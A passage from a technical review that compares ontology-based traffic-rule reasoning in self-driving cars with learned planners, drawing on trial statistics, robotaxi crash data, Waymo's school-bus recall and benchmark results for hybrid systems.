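These projects built on earlier competitions, which Badue and colleagues describe. In 2004, every car in a 142-mile desert race failed within the first few miles. In 2007, the cars had to drive a 60-mile course through a mock city in California, obeying the state's traffic rules among other self-driving cars and cars with human drivers. Six of the 11 finalists finished within the six-hour limit. Badue and colleagues consider these challenges much simpler than driving in everyday traffic.

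The German drives support part of the case for ontologies. Engineers can give a car enough knowledge to get through real traffic on a prepared route by writing down which lanes connect, who has priority and when to wait. An ontology can hold the same knowledge. Lanelet2, the map format in the 2026 Kyushu project, descends from the one used for the Bertha Benz drive.

But the drives don't show that a car can derive its decisions with an OWL reasoner. A state machine checks only a few conditions at a time, so it avoids most of the delays that a reasoner can cause. It also has a simple memory, because a car in the "waiting" state stays in that state until some condition triggers a change. The Nagoya system starts over in every cycle, so a missed detection could change its command from one cycle to the next.

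The drives also do not show that engineers can reuse and extend an ontology, which is the main reason for using one. The engineers in both German projects chose their routes in advance and could adjust the software to them. A better test of reuse would be to take the rules to an unfamiliar town, replace only the map, and count how many rules need changing.

### From a good trial to safe driving

Suppose a group reports that its car made the right decision, in time, at every intersection in a trial. It's tempting to conclude that the car would be safe in traffic, but that conclusion needs all of the following to be true:

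1. The decisions really were right. This requires a judge other than the software and its developers. Armand and colleagues checked whether the conclusions made sense, and the Nagoya abstracts emphasise promptness. The Queensland overtaking study did use outside judges, but they watched simulated manoeuvres.
2. The trial resembled ordinary traffic. On a closed road, researchers can make sure that everyone follows the rules. In a city, the car also meets people who run across the road and drivers who take priority that isn't theirs.
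3. Perception and maps work as well elsewhere as they did in the trial. A test area is usually small enough for the researchers to check its map by hand. Results from a dry afternoon also say little about how well the car detects a motorcycle at night in the rain.
4. The car carries out its decisions safely. "Give Way" helps only if the path planner stops the car in a suitable place and the brakes respond in time. The Kyushu work comes closest to testing this, but its abstracts contain no results about how safely the car moved.
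5. Wrong decisions are rare enough. The next part shows how little a small trial can establish about this, even if nothing goes wrong.
6. Right-of-way mistakes are the main danger. A car can decide correctly at every intersection and still hit a cyclist on a straight road, or another driver can hit it while it has priority.

The vehicle tests give some support to the first and fourth conditions, at least for simple scenes. The second and third are mostly assumptions. The sixth is false for driving as a whole, so even a perfect right-of-way system would need good perception, planning and collision avoidance to make a car safe.

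### How much 30 correct decisions prove

The fifth condition is a matter of statistics. Suppose the car makes a wrong decision with probability *p*, independently each time. The chance that it makes no mistakes in *n* decisions is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A car that is wrong one time in ten has a 4% chance of making 30 correct decisions in a row, so a flawless run of 30 is fairly good evidence that the error rate is below 10%. But a car that is wrong one time in 50 has a 55% chance of the same result, so the trial can't rule out a 2% error rate. At 20 such decisions a day, a car with that error rate would make a mistake every two or three days.

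The highest error rate still compatible with a flawless trial at 95% confidence is the rate that makes the formula equal 0.05. For large *n*, this rate is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 30 decisions it gives 10%, and the exact answer is 9.5%. The rule applies only if there were no errors. With one error in 30, the limit rises to about 15%.

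The decisions also have to be independent, which is hard to achieve in practice. Suppose the 30 decisions come from ten passes through each of three intersections. If the map is right at an intersection, it is right on all ten passes, so the trial is good evidence about those three intersections but very weak evidence about any other. For errors that depend on the intersection, *n* is closer to 3 than to 30, and a flawless trial is compatible with an error rate of up to 63%.

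Counting every run of the reasoner would be even more misleading. In the French trial it ran twice a second, so a one-minute approach would produce 120 sets of conclusions, all about the same two cars, the same pedestrian and the same stop. As a test of how the system handles different situations, the trial has a sample size of one, which makes the upper limit 95%.

In the United States, there is roughly one fatal crash for every 100 million miles (160 million kilometres) that people drive. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car's rate is no higher, researchers would have to drive it about three times that distance, 480 million kilometres, without a fatal crash. A car driving day and night at 40 kilometres an hour would take almost 1,400 years to do this. The distance is equal to about 44 million trips on the longer of the two planned courses in Kyushu. Even then, the result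 would apply only to similar roads, and only if the software had stayed much the same throughout.

Large robotaxi fleets can drive distances on this scale. A university group with one car can't, but it can still test right-of-way decisions much more thoroughly than the published trials did. For example, it could install the reasoner in cars that people drive and have independent judges compare its commands with video of each encounter. The reasoner wouldn't be connected to the brakes or steering, so a wrong "Go" would endanger nobody. If the cars passed through 3,000 different intersections and the judges found no errors, the upper limit on the error rate would be about 0.1%. At 20 decisions a day, that limit still allows one wrong decision every 50 days, so the car would need a separate system to prevent collisions.

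## How the approach compares with learned perception and planning

An ontology can't replace learned perception, because the facts it reasons over come from learned detectors. Before the car in Nagoya can conclude that it has to give way, a neural network has to find the oncoming car in the camera images or lidar data. An ontology could only replace the later software that decides what the car does. That makes it an alternative to a learned planner, whose behaviour comes from training instead of written rules.

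No large robotaxi operator appears to use an OWL reasoner for driving decisions, so the evidence for ontologies still comes from the handful of trials in Nagoya, France and Kyushu. By contrast, cars that rely heavily on learned components carry tens of thousands of passengers a day.

### How a learned planner works

A learned planner is a neural network that takes in a description of the scene and outputs a path for the next few seconds. In imitation learning, engineers train it on recordings of human driving. They give it the scene at one moment, compare its path with the one the driver took, and adjust the network's weights slightly to reduce the difference. After millions of such adjustments, the network will usually wait before turning right across an oncoming car's path because the drivers in the recordings waited, even though nobody programmed the rule in Article 37 into it.

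When a network learns by imitating recorded drivers, small errors can build up. If the car drifts 30 centimetres to one side, its view of the road is one that the recordings rarely include, so the network's next output is likely to be a little worse. Reinforcement learning avoids this by letting the network drive in a simulator, with a reward for making progress and a penalty for collisions. The network makes many mistakes during this training, so it learns to recover from them.

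In a modular system, the planner receives a list of detected objects and a map, much like the facts a reasoner would get. An engineer could therefore replace that planner with an ontology and a path planner, and compare the two versions. An end-to-end system trains perception and planning together, from camera images to the path, and may have no readable list in between, so there may be nowhere to attach the ontology.

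### The record on public roads

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million kilometres) without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area by the end of June 2026. Its cars completed about 51,000 rides a day in California in September, according to regulators' data that Hubbard (2026) describes in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

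Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The figures for intersections are the most relevant to right of way. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, whereas average human drivers would have had about 404 over the same distance. Waymo's peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles found the same 96% reduction. The reduction in rear-end crashes with injuries was only 48%. The data include crashes regardless of fault, and a planner can't do much about a driver who hits the car from behind.

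These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a car needs an ontology to handle priority safely. But they come from a complete system with lidar, detailed maps, a restricted service area and remote staff who can advise the car. The crash data don't show how much of the improvement comes from the learned planner, or whether some of the car's traffic rules are hand-written.

The human benchmark also has weaknesses. Many crashes never reach the police, so Waymo adjusts the human injury rate on the assumption that 32% go unreported. Without this adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.6 instead of 3.77, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on it. The benchmark covers surface streets but not freeways, the cities have hardly any snow, and Waymo couldn't adjust for the time of day. The benchmark also includes drunk and drowsy drivers. A comparison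 with sober, attentive drivers would be more demanding, but nobody knows how many miles they drive.

Empty cars also bias the comparison. Hubbard reports that Waymo drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger, so on those miles nobody in the car can be hurt, whereas a human-driven car always has at least a driver. The airbag figures should be less sensitive to this, and they show the same 82% reduction.

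Deaths are harder to assess because they are rare. Starting from a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a self-driving fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles (440 million kilometres) without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no deadlier than human drivers. Waymo's total mileage is slightly below that, and its published table combines deaths with serious injuries, so it doesn't give a separate fatality rate. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also note that catastrophic crashes are rare and that the cars drive only on roads Waymo has mapped in advance.

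The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, published its own analysis of crashes from 2021 to 2024 in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Companies had to report even trivial contacts for most of that period, so the researchers kept only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. Their overall crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

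IIHS could calculate a crash rate per mile only for Waymo, because companies must report their crashes but not their mileage, and the others didn't volunteer it. Without mileage, a growing fleet can seem to be getting more dangerous. Enrico (2026) reports in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as the fleet expanded, while the rate per mile fell.

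Tesla's record is much shorter. Compton (2026) reports in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* that the company announced this figure in July 2026. A driver with the human crash rate in Waymo's table would have about a 54% chance of covering that distance without an airbag crash, so the claim is weak evidence even if Tesla defines "notable" sensibly. Tesla's new Cybercab then had eight crashes in its first two months of service, according to Loynds (2026) in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* adds that four of them happened in driverless service at about 8 kilometres an hour or less. The two with reported injuries happened in high-speed tests with a test driver.

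### Rules against learning in simulation

A benchmark can test the planner separately from the rest of the car by giving every planner the same scenes and the same perfect list of objects. nuPlan, the best-known benchmark of this kind, replays recorded city traffic in a simulator. In its closed-loop tests, the planner's choices move the car and determine what happens next. A planner gets up to 100 points for progress, comfort and keeping a safe distance, and loses most or all of them if it causes a collision.

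In 2023, a simple rule-based planner did best. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues described it in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*. Their planner, PDM-Closed, follows the centre of the lane and uses the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula from traffic research, to choose its acceleration. When the car in front is going at the same speed, the formula is

acceleration = *a* · [1 − (*v*/*v*₀)⁴ − ((*s*₀ + *vT*)/*s*)²]

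where *v* is the car's speed, *v*₀ the speed it would like to drive, *s* the gap to the car in front, *s*₀ the smallest acceptable gap, *T* the desired time gap and *a* the maximum acceleration. Take a car at 40 kilometres an hour that would like to drive at 50, with *a* = 1.5 metres per second squared, *s*₀ = 1 metre and *T* = 1.5 seconds. With a gap of 30 metres, it accelerates gently, at about 0.4 metres per second squared. With a gap of 20 metres, it slows down at about 0.3.

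PDM-Closed combines five target speeds with three positions in the lane, which gives 15 possible paths. It simulates each path for a few seconds, assuming other road users keep their speed and direction, and picks the highest-scoring one. It scored 92 to 93 points on a standard set of scenarios, while the learned planners in the comparison scored 50 to 73.

Learned planners have mostly caught up since then. In 2024, Cheng, Chen and Chen reported that their planner, PLUTO, was the first learned one to beat PDM-Closed, though it used hand-written scoring rules to choose among its paths. A year later, *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance*, by Zheng, Liang and colleagues, reported results for their Diffusion Planner with and without such rules. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues trained another planner, CaRL, by reinforcement learning alone.

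| Planner | Standard scenarios, recorded traffic | Standard scenarios, reactive traffic | Hard scenarios, recorded traffic | Hard scenarios, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 93 | 92 | 65 | 75 |
| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 90 | 83 | 76 | 69 |
| Diffusion Planner with rules | 94 | 93 | 79 | 82 |
| CaRL (learned) | 91 | 91 | – | – |

The other cars repeat their recorded movements in "recorded traffic" and respond to the planner's car in "reactive traffic". The selection of hard scenarios was unfair to PDM-Closed, because Cheng and colleagues had run it on 100 scenarios of each type and kept the 20 on which it did worst. The apparent advantage of learned planners on those scenarios in recorded traffic is therefore not a fair comparison. The reactive tests may favor PDM-Closed, because the simulated cars follow the same Intelligent Driver Model that it uses.

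None of these rule-based planners uses an ontology. PDM-Closed has no classes, triples or right-of-way rules, and it waits for an oncoming car only because its simulation predicts a collision. Its success shows how much a planner can do with simple geometry and a good scoring function, which arguably weakens the case for ontologies as much as the case for neural networks. No published test appears to compare an ontology-based planner with a learned one on the same closed-loop benchmark. The closest is the comparison by Liu and colleagues, in which SWRL rules improved the warnings given to a vision-language model, but a learned model did the planning in both versions.

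Researchers could make a direct comparison by connecting the Nagoya rules to the path planner in PDM-Closed, converting the benchmark's maps into triples, and counting how often the rules prevent an error or make the car wait unnecessarily.

### The case for explicit knowledge

The argument for explicit knowledge starts with traffic law, which is already written down and which Luettin and colleagues call a crucial source of knowledge. It seems wasteful to make a network infer from thousands of recordings a rule that Article 37 states in one sentence. A network trained on recordings also learns what drivers do, which may differ from what the law requires. If many drivers in the data roll slowly past stop signs, an imitation planner will learn to do the same.

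Engineers have good reason to check a planner against traffic law, but that doesn't mean they should derive every decision from it. The law contains terms such as "appropriate speed", which engineers have to define themselves, and Waymo's record at intersections shows that a car with a great deal of learned software can avoid nearly all injury crashes there.

Another premise is that training data contains few examples of rare situations. Luettin and colleagues write that deep learning tends to make unpredictable and critical errors when conditions differ from those in training. Waymo's recalls support this. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, submitted to the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes how, on 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road that it could not cross. In April and May, several cars drove into closed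 construction zones on freeways. Seven did so on a single day, by passing between the cones.

However, the amount of data on rare events depends on the size of the fleet. An event that occurs once in 10 million miles will have happened to Waymo's cars about 27 times, but almost certainly never to a university's test car. Simulation can supply more examples, but only of events that somebody has put into the simulator.

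Rules depend on foresight too, but they generalise well when a rare situation combines familiar things in a new way, such as a stop sign on a road the car has never seen. The best evidence on which approach handles rare situations better is probably *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024), in which Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues tested leading nuPlan planners on unusual scenes, including crashed vehicles and roadworks. Neither the rule-based planners nor the learned ones could handle them safely.

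The strongest premise may be that people can inspect a derivation, while a network's weights offer nothing comparable. Companies that use learned components can still diagnose some faults. In the school-bus case below, Waymo's engineers traced the fault to a particular interaction within weeks. But outsiders usually can't see what those engineers can, and a regulator might reasonably want a derivation it can check for itself. So far, there is no evidence that cars with inspectable decisions crash less often.

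### The case against it

Critics argue that rules don't scale, and the published systems are small. Armand and colleagues used 14 rules, and Luettin and colleagues find that many automotive ontologies cover only specific concepts and use cases. The main difficulty is that rules can conflict in some situations. Fourteen rules form 91 pairs, and 200 rules form 19,900. Many pairs obviously can't conflict, and a reasoner can help find those that do, but somebody then has to decide which rule takes priority.

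A learned planner still requires some of this work. Engineers who retrain it can't tell from the weights which behaviours have changed, so they have to test everything again. But they don't have to write the behaviours one by one, and a larger fleet gives them more data.

The next objection is that much driving skill is tacit, meaning that good drivers can't state it as rules. For example, it is hard to write a rule for how far the car in Nagoya should edge into the intersection while it waits, or how hard it should brake for a child who is walking towards the kerb but looking at the road. The Kyushu group measured where bus drivers look, presumably because asking them would not have been enough.

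In the nuPlan tests, Dauner and colleagues also scored the planners on how closely they matched the human driver's path. PDM-Closed got only 42 points, compared with 86 for a simple network, so its formula misses a lot of what people do. But the network drove much worse, scoring 50 to 54 points in the closed-loop tests. Much of human driving style evidently isn't necessary for a good closed-loop score, at least in simulated scenes that last 15 seconds.

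Rigid rules may also fail when drivers have to negotiate. When two lanes merge in heavy traffic, a car that waits for a gap large enough to satisfy a rule may wait a very long time. Human drivers creep forward, watch whether the other driver slows down, and then go or give up. The Nagoya rules do not include this behavior, and without it two cars can each wait for the other, as in the earlier examples.

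In nuPlan's reactive traffic, the Diffusion Planner's score fell from 90 points to 83, while PDM-Closed lost only one point. But the simulated cars there mostly follow the vehicle in front and don't negotiate over who goes first, so the test provides little evidence of how well either planner negotiates. Stronger evidence comes from *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), in which Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained a planner on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving among copies of itself. It learned to deal with other drivers without any human examples and outperformed earlier systems on three benchmarks, including nuPlan. For busy merges and narrow streets, this approach looks more promising than writing the rules by hand.

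### School buses as a test case

Waymo's cars repeatedly broke a short, explicit rule that is important for children's safety. In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side of the bus. Drivers coming the other way have to stop too, unless the road is divided, for example by a central barrier.

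By late November 2025, the Austin school district had documented 19 cases, which Topka (2025) of NHTSA raised with Waymo in an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*. The following month, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles and explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

According to the report, cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus drove on before the bus had turned off its lights or retracted its arm. Waymo had designed the software to keep cars out of the way of "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car to clear the way. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to this behaviour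 and no collisions.

Perception was therefore not the main problem in these cases, since the cars had begun to respond to the bus. Two reasonable aims conflicted, and the wrong one won. In the defeasible logic described earlier, with [O] for an obligation and [F] for a prohibition, the conflict looks like this:

```
r1:  busSignalsActive         ⇒  [O] stayStopped
r2:  blockingPriorityVehicle  ⇒  [F] stayStopped
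r1 > r2
```

With all three lines, the car stays stopped whatever the prediction software predicts about the bus. Waymo's remedy had much the same effect, because the updated software no longer prioritizes moving out of the way over staying stopped for the bus. An explicit rule could therefore have prevented these violations, but only together with the ranking in the last line, because the reasoner would draw neither conclusion from r1 and r2 alone.

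The engineers might well have left out the ranking. The feature for priority vehicles existed before August without causing this behaviour, probably because its condition was rarely true beside a stopped school bus. An ontology would have had an advantage here, because a program could put each pair of conditions into a test scene. If the two duties were declared incompatible, the reasoner would report this pair as a contradiction before any car encountered it on the road. Somebody would still have to choose the ranking, and the right choice isn't always obvious, for example when the priority vehicle is an ambulance behind a car that is waiting for the bus.

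The recall report doesn't say whether engineers wrote the two priorities or the software learned them. A written preference for keeping out of the way may have been part of the cause, so the case doesn't show that learning failed where rules would have worked.

An incident after the recall had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus picking up children. According to preliminary findings in the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally.

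Rule r1 would not have helped, because its condition was false in the car's knowledge base. Even a stricter rule that required positive evidence that the signals were off would have let the car go, because the assistant's answer, a human error in grounding, counted as that evidence. The car would have remained stopped only if the rule had also required its own cameras to confirm the answer.

The construction-zone recall involved both kinds of failure. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both. Waymo changed the priorities, improved the recognition, and made the cars slow down whenever they detect that they may be in such a zone. A ranking of rules would have covered only the first of these changes.

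Waymo said its November update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The five other vehicles in Austin suggest that this may be true. But a fault in a software release can affect the whole fleet at once, unlike a single driver's mistake in passing a bus. An error in a shared ontology would spread the same way.

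The violations continued into 2026, and Audacy reports another on 25 March, again while children were boarding. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that NHTSA opened a review on 9 November to find out whether the recall had fixed the defect. NHTSA said that most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo finished the update. Waymo says it has not received a school-bus citation since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). NHTSA also aims to establish what caused the later incidents. If they resemble the one in January, Waymo needs a more reliable way to tell whether a bus's lights are flashing, which a traffic rule can't provide.

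## Systems that combine explicit knowledge with learned models

Most recent research on explicit driving knowledge also uses a language model or a learned planner. The systems differ mainly in when they use the written knowledge. For the car in Nagoya, software could add Article 37 to a language model's input, remove "turn now" from the actions the model may choose, or check the chosen action before the car executes it. Engineers could also use an ontology months earlier to build simulated right turns for training and testing.

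An ontology mainly guarantees that every conclusion follows from the stated facts and rules. In the systems described so far, a neural network supplies the facts, so this guarantee still holds, but the facts may be false. When a network also takes the conclusions as input and selects the action, that action may conflict with the conclusions.

### Answering questions from a graph of the scene

In *KLDrive*, a language model answers questions about a recorded traffic scene, but it can look up facts only through a fixed set of tools.

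The facts come from three detectors, one using cameras, one using lidar and one using both. The best of them finds 77% of the objects that people marked in the recordings, and all three together find 88%. Because the combined list contains duplicates and false alarms, the software calculates a score called the energy for each possible selection of detections and keeps the selection with the lowest energy. Confident detections lower the energy, especially if several detectors agree. Likely duplicates and objects with little support from neighbouring frames raise it.

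Suppose two detectors report cars 40 centimetres apart, and the software chooses the lowest total score. Using invented numbers, each car contributes −2, and keeping both adds a penalty of 3. The total is −2 with one car and −1 with both, so the software keeps one. It also drops a faint detection that contributes −0.5 but gets a penalty of 1 for appearing in only one frame. This removes false alarms, but it could also remove a child who has just stepped out from behind a van. The software can also fill a gap in an object's track using the object's positions before and after the gap, but a moving car wouldn't have the later position yet.

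The language model then plans a series of tool calls. To find out how many cars are in front of a standing pedestrian, it needs three:

```
Count(RelSelect(Resolve(standing pedestrian), front, car))
```

`Resolve` finds the pedestrian, `RelSelect` finds the cars in front of that person, and `Count` counts them. These tools are ordinary programs, so the count is exact for the objects in the graph.

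The table gives the percentage of correct answers on questions from NuScenes-QA, a benchmark of recorded driving scenes. MAPLM, a language model trained on driving data, was the strongest competitor.

| Type of question | MAPLM | KLDrive | KLDrive with human-labelled facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | 79.3 | 74.7 | 88.6 |
| How many? | 18.5 | 64.5 | 78.9 |
| What is it? | 60.7 | 54.3 | 80.1 |
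| What is it doing? | 58.4 | 57.8 | 85.7 |
| Are these two doing the same? | 70.6 | 53.2 | 82.0 |
| All questions | 60.2 | 65.0 | 84.5 |

KLDrive scored higher overall only because of the counting questions, and MAPLM did better on the other four types. KLDrive fell 35 percentage points short of a perfect score. Giving it human-labelled facts recovered 19 of those points, so perception accounts for more than half of its errors. Many of the remaining errors come from questions that take several steps. Even with human-labelled facts, KLDrive correctly answered only 54% of the counting questions that involve relations between objects, compared with 85% of the simpler ones.

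The tools clearly improved the language model's accuracy, which was 84.5% with them. When the same model received the graph without them, its accuracy was 44% according to the paper's text and 53.5% according to its table.

On GVQA, where answers are full sentences, KLDrive roughly tied with DriveLM, another model trained on driving data. KLDrive scored 42.45 and DriveLM 42.16 on SPICE, which compares the meaning of an answer with that of a reference sentence. The general-purpose model LLaVA scored higher, at 43.75 in the paper's table, although the paper calls KLDrive's result the best. LLaVA did far worse on the two other measures of sentence quality, so its higher SPICE score probably doesn't mean its answers were better.

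People can trace each KLDrive answer back to particular objects and tool calls, but the language model may still call the wrong tool. The tool for existence questions returns "no" whenever it finds nothing, which is a closed-world assumption. If all three detectors miss a pedestrian, the answer will be wrong even though people can trace it. The tests covered only question answering. On a small Nvidia Jetson computer, each answer took 57 seconds on average.

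### Looking up traffic law

Language models can also read traffic law as ordinary text, so nobody has to translate it into logic first. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Driving with Regulation*, describe a system called DriveReg that does this for Boston, Los Angeles and Singapore. A vision-language model describes the camera images and writes a search query. A search program then finds the paragraphs most similar to the query in the local laws and driving manuals, and picks out the most relevant sentences. The language model GPT-4o uses these to judge whether each possible action is legal and whether it follows safety advice, and the system accepts only actions that do both.

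In one Singapore scene, DriveReg correctly rejected the car's proposed right turn at a red light, which is often legal in the United States but not in Singapore. To adapt the system to another city, engineers replace the documents instead of writing a new module of rules.

The researchers tested DriveReg on 360 written scenarios and 140 real scenes. These are the percentages of actions whose legality it judged correctly:

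| Test | GPT-4o alone | DriveReg |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary written scenarios | 91 | 98 |
| Hard written scenarios | 86 | 99 |
| Real scenes, Boston | 86 | 94 |
| Real scenes, Los Angeles | 91 | 95 |
| Real scenes, Singapore | 84 | 91 |

On the hard scenarios, most of the improvement came from the search, since GPT-4o reached 95% with the same retrieved rules but without DriveReg's reasoning steps. Results were lower on real scenes partly because of perception errors. In some scenes, the vision-language model mistook a solid line for a broken one, which can't happen in written scenarios that specify the line type.

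Cai and colleagues also ran DriveReg in a car in Los Angeles while a person drove. They report that it reliably found the relevant rules and made safe, legal decisions, but they don't say how many decisions it made or how many were wrong. Each decision took one to two seconds, during which a car at 40 kilometres an hour travels 11 to 22 metres.

DriveReg lists the rules behind each judgment so that a person can check them, but it does not prove that the judgment follows from those rules. Its search may also miss a rule. In a test of 20 hard Boston scenarios, the search found every necessary rule, but finding them all in 20 scenarios is compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. The list of actions also has no separate option for waiting. For the right turn in Nagoya, DriveReg would evaluate turning at the current speed, while accelerating or while slowing down. If it rejected all three,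 another component would have to decide what to do.

*SafeDriveRAG* (Ye, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses retrieval for a wider range of safety knowledge. Its graph links passages and pictures from traffic laws, driving guides and accident manuals to the things they mention. The search starts from keywords in a question, follows links to related entries, and gives the best matches to a vision-language model. In tests of five models small enough for a car's computer, retrieval raised scores by an average of 14.6 points on general traffic safety, 8.8 on rare situations and 4.7 on accident videos.

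With retrieval, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 57%, while a 7-billion-parameter version without it scored 53%. But on multiple-choice questions with several correct answers, three of the five models did worse with retrieval. In one comparison, the graph search took 884 seconds, while a plain text search took 46 seconds and scored only 1.9 points lower. All these tests measured question answering, so they don't show whether retrieval would help a car drive better.

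### Removing bad options before the model chooses

Rules can have a firmer effect if they limit what a language model may choose. *Hybrid-Driving* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a highway simulator. Its software divides the area around the car into front, rear, left and right. It gives each part a danger level from 0, if a collision is at least four seconds away, to 4, if it is less than a second away. An empty part gets −1. Six levels for each of the four parts give 1,296 possible scenes.

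A graph records how often each action led from one scene to another in about 100,000 simulated frames. Suppose braking in a certain scene led 80 times to a scene with a risk of 0.2 and 20 times to one with a risk of 1.2. The expected risk of braking is then 0.4. Hand-written rules remove unreasonable actions, and the language model GPT-3.5 chooses from the rest, taking their expected risks into account.

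The table shows the percentage of drives without a collision, from 40 drives of 30 decisions in each kind of traffic:

| Method | 4 lanes, density 2 | 5 lanes, density 2.5 | 5 lanes, density 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 7.5 | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| With the graph | 17.5 | 22.5 | 15 |
| With the rules | 50 | 30 | 15 |
| With both | 80 | 72.5 | 45 |

The graph and the rules together helped much more than either alone. DiLu, an earlier system that gives a language model a memory of past driving, scored 70%, 65% and 35% in the same settings. A difference of 7.5 to 10 points is only three or four drives in 40, so it could be due to chance.

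The language model can't choose an action that the rules have removed. But with both methods, 20% to 55% of drives ended in a collision, even though the simulator provided exact positions. So the rules allowed dangerous actions, or the car reached situations in which no safe action was left.

If the graph doesn't contain the current scene, the software looks for the most similar one by comparing the proportions between the four danger levels. It first converts the levels to positive numbers, so that −1 becomes 1 and 4 becomes 11. If it then divides each number by their total, as this kind of comparison requires, four empty parts each become 0.25, and so do four parts with a collision less than a second away. With the printed formula, the software would therefore treat an empty road and the most dangerous possible scene as identical.

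*Vehicle Decision-Making System Based on Knowledge Graphs and Large Models*, a Chinese paper, describes a design in which rules over a knowledge graph produce initial decisions and a language model refines and explains them. In a simulated city, the graph's decisions were more than 95% accurate and took less than 60 milliseconds on average. The researchers also tested the system on a real off-road vehicle, where it was more accurate than the graph or the language model alone, though an off-road trial provides little evidence about how well it handles right of way.

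### Scoring possible paths against written advice

Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *KnowVal*, use written knowledge to choose among paths that a learned planner has already produced. Their graph contains traffic laws, advice on defensive driving and ethical guidelines, such as slowing down near a puddle to avoid splashing pedestrians. For each scene, a small language model retrieves 16 passages in their original wording. The planner proposes up to 20 paths, and a separate network, the value model, scores each path against each passage from −1 for a violation to 1 for compliance. The total score of a path is

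score = (1/Z) · (s₁ + 0.7s₂ + 0.7²s₃ + …)

where s₁ is the score for the most relevant passage, s₂ for the next, and Z is the sum of the weights. The car follows the path with the highest total.

The most relevant passage accounts for 30% of the total and the tenth for only 1.2%. Going from full compliance with the tenth passage to a complete violation lowers the total by 0.024, while lowering the first passage's score by 0.1 lowers it by 0.030. A serious violation can therefore matter less than a slight one if the search ranked its passage lower. A rulebook avoids this because engineers rank its rules by importance.

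KnowVal improved several learned planners. On Bench2Drive, a simulated test in which the planner controls the car, it raised the SimLingo planner's driving score from 85.07 to 88.42 and its share of successful drives from 67.3% to 69.0%. On nuScenes, which compares planned paths with recorded traffic, it reduced the average collision rate of one planner from 0.43% to 0.33% and of another from 0.13% to 0.12%. Xia and colleagues report no road test.

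Some of the improvement comes from comparing several paths and choosing the best, rather than from retrieving the right passages. In one set of Bench2Drive tests, the system scored 87.61 with properly retrieved passages and 86.18 with random ones, while SimLingo scored 85.07. A value model that used no written knowledge scored 85.92. Bench2Drive also doesn't deduct points for some of the behavior the knowledge is meant to prevent, such as splashing a pedestrian.

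A person can see which passages led to a path's score. But a high score does not guarantee that the path complies with those passages, because the scores come from a network trained mostly on labels from another AI model.

### Relevant rules that don't apply

A search for "pedestrian" and "crossing" may return a sensible rule about pedestrians at crossings even if its conditions aren't met. Liu and colleagues, whose SWRL warnings appeared earlier, measured how often this happens. They rebuilt the search methods of KnowVal and DriveReg for their own collection of 177 rules, and compared the results with the rules that their reasoner had used to derive the risks in each scene. These are the results for the rules that directly identify a risk:

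| Search method | Rules retrieved | Applicable rules found | Retrieved rules that applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowVal style | 5 | 18% | 11% |
| KnowVal style | 16 | 66% | 8% |
| DriveReg style | 5 | 29% | 13% |
| DriveReg style | 16 | 34% | 4% |

In one scene, a vehicle ahead braked suddenly for a pedestrian whom the ego vehicle's camera couldn't see. The KnowVal-style search found rules about pedestrians, including one about a person lying in the road, and the driving model braked gently. The reasoner applied a different rule, that unexpected braking for no visible reason may mean something hidden is crossing. Given this warning, the driving model braked hard.

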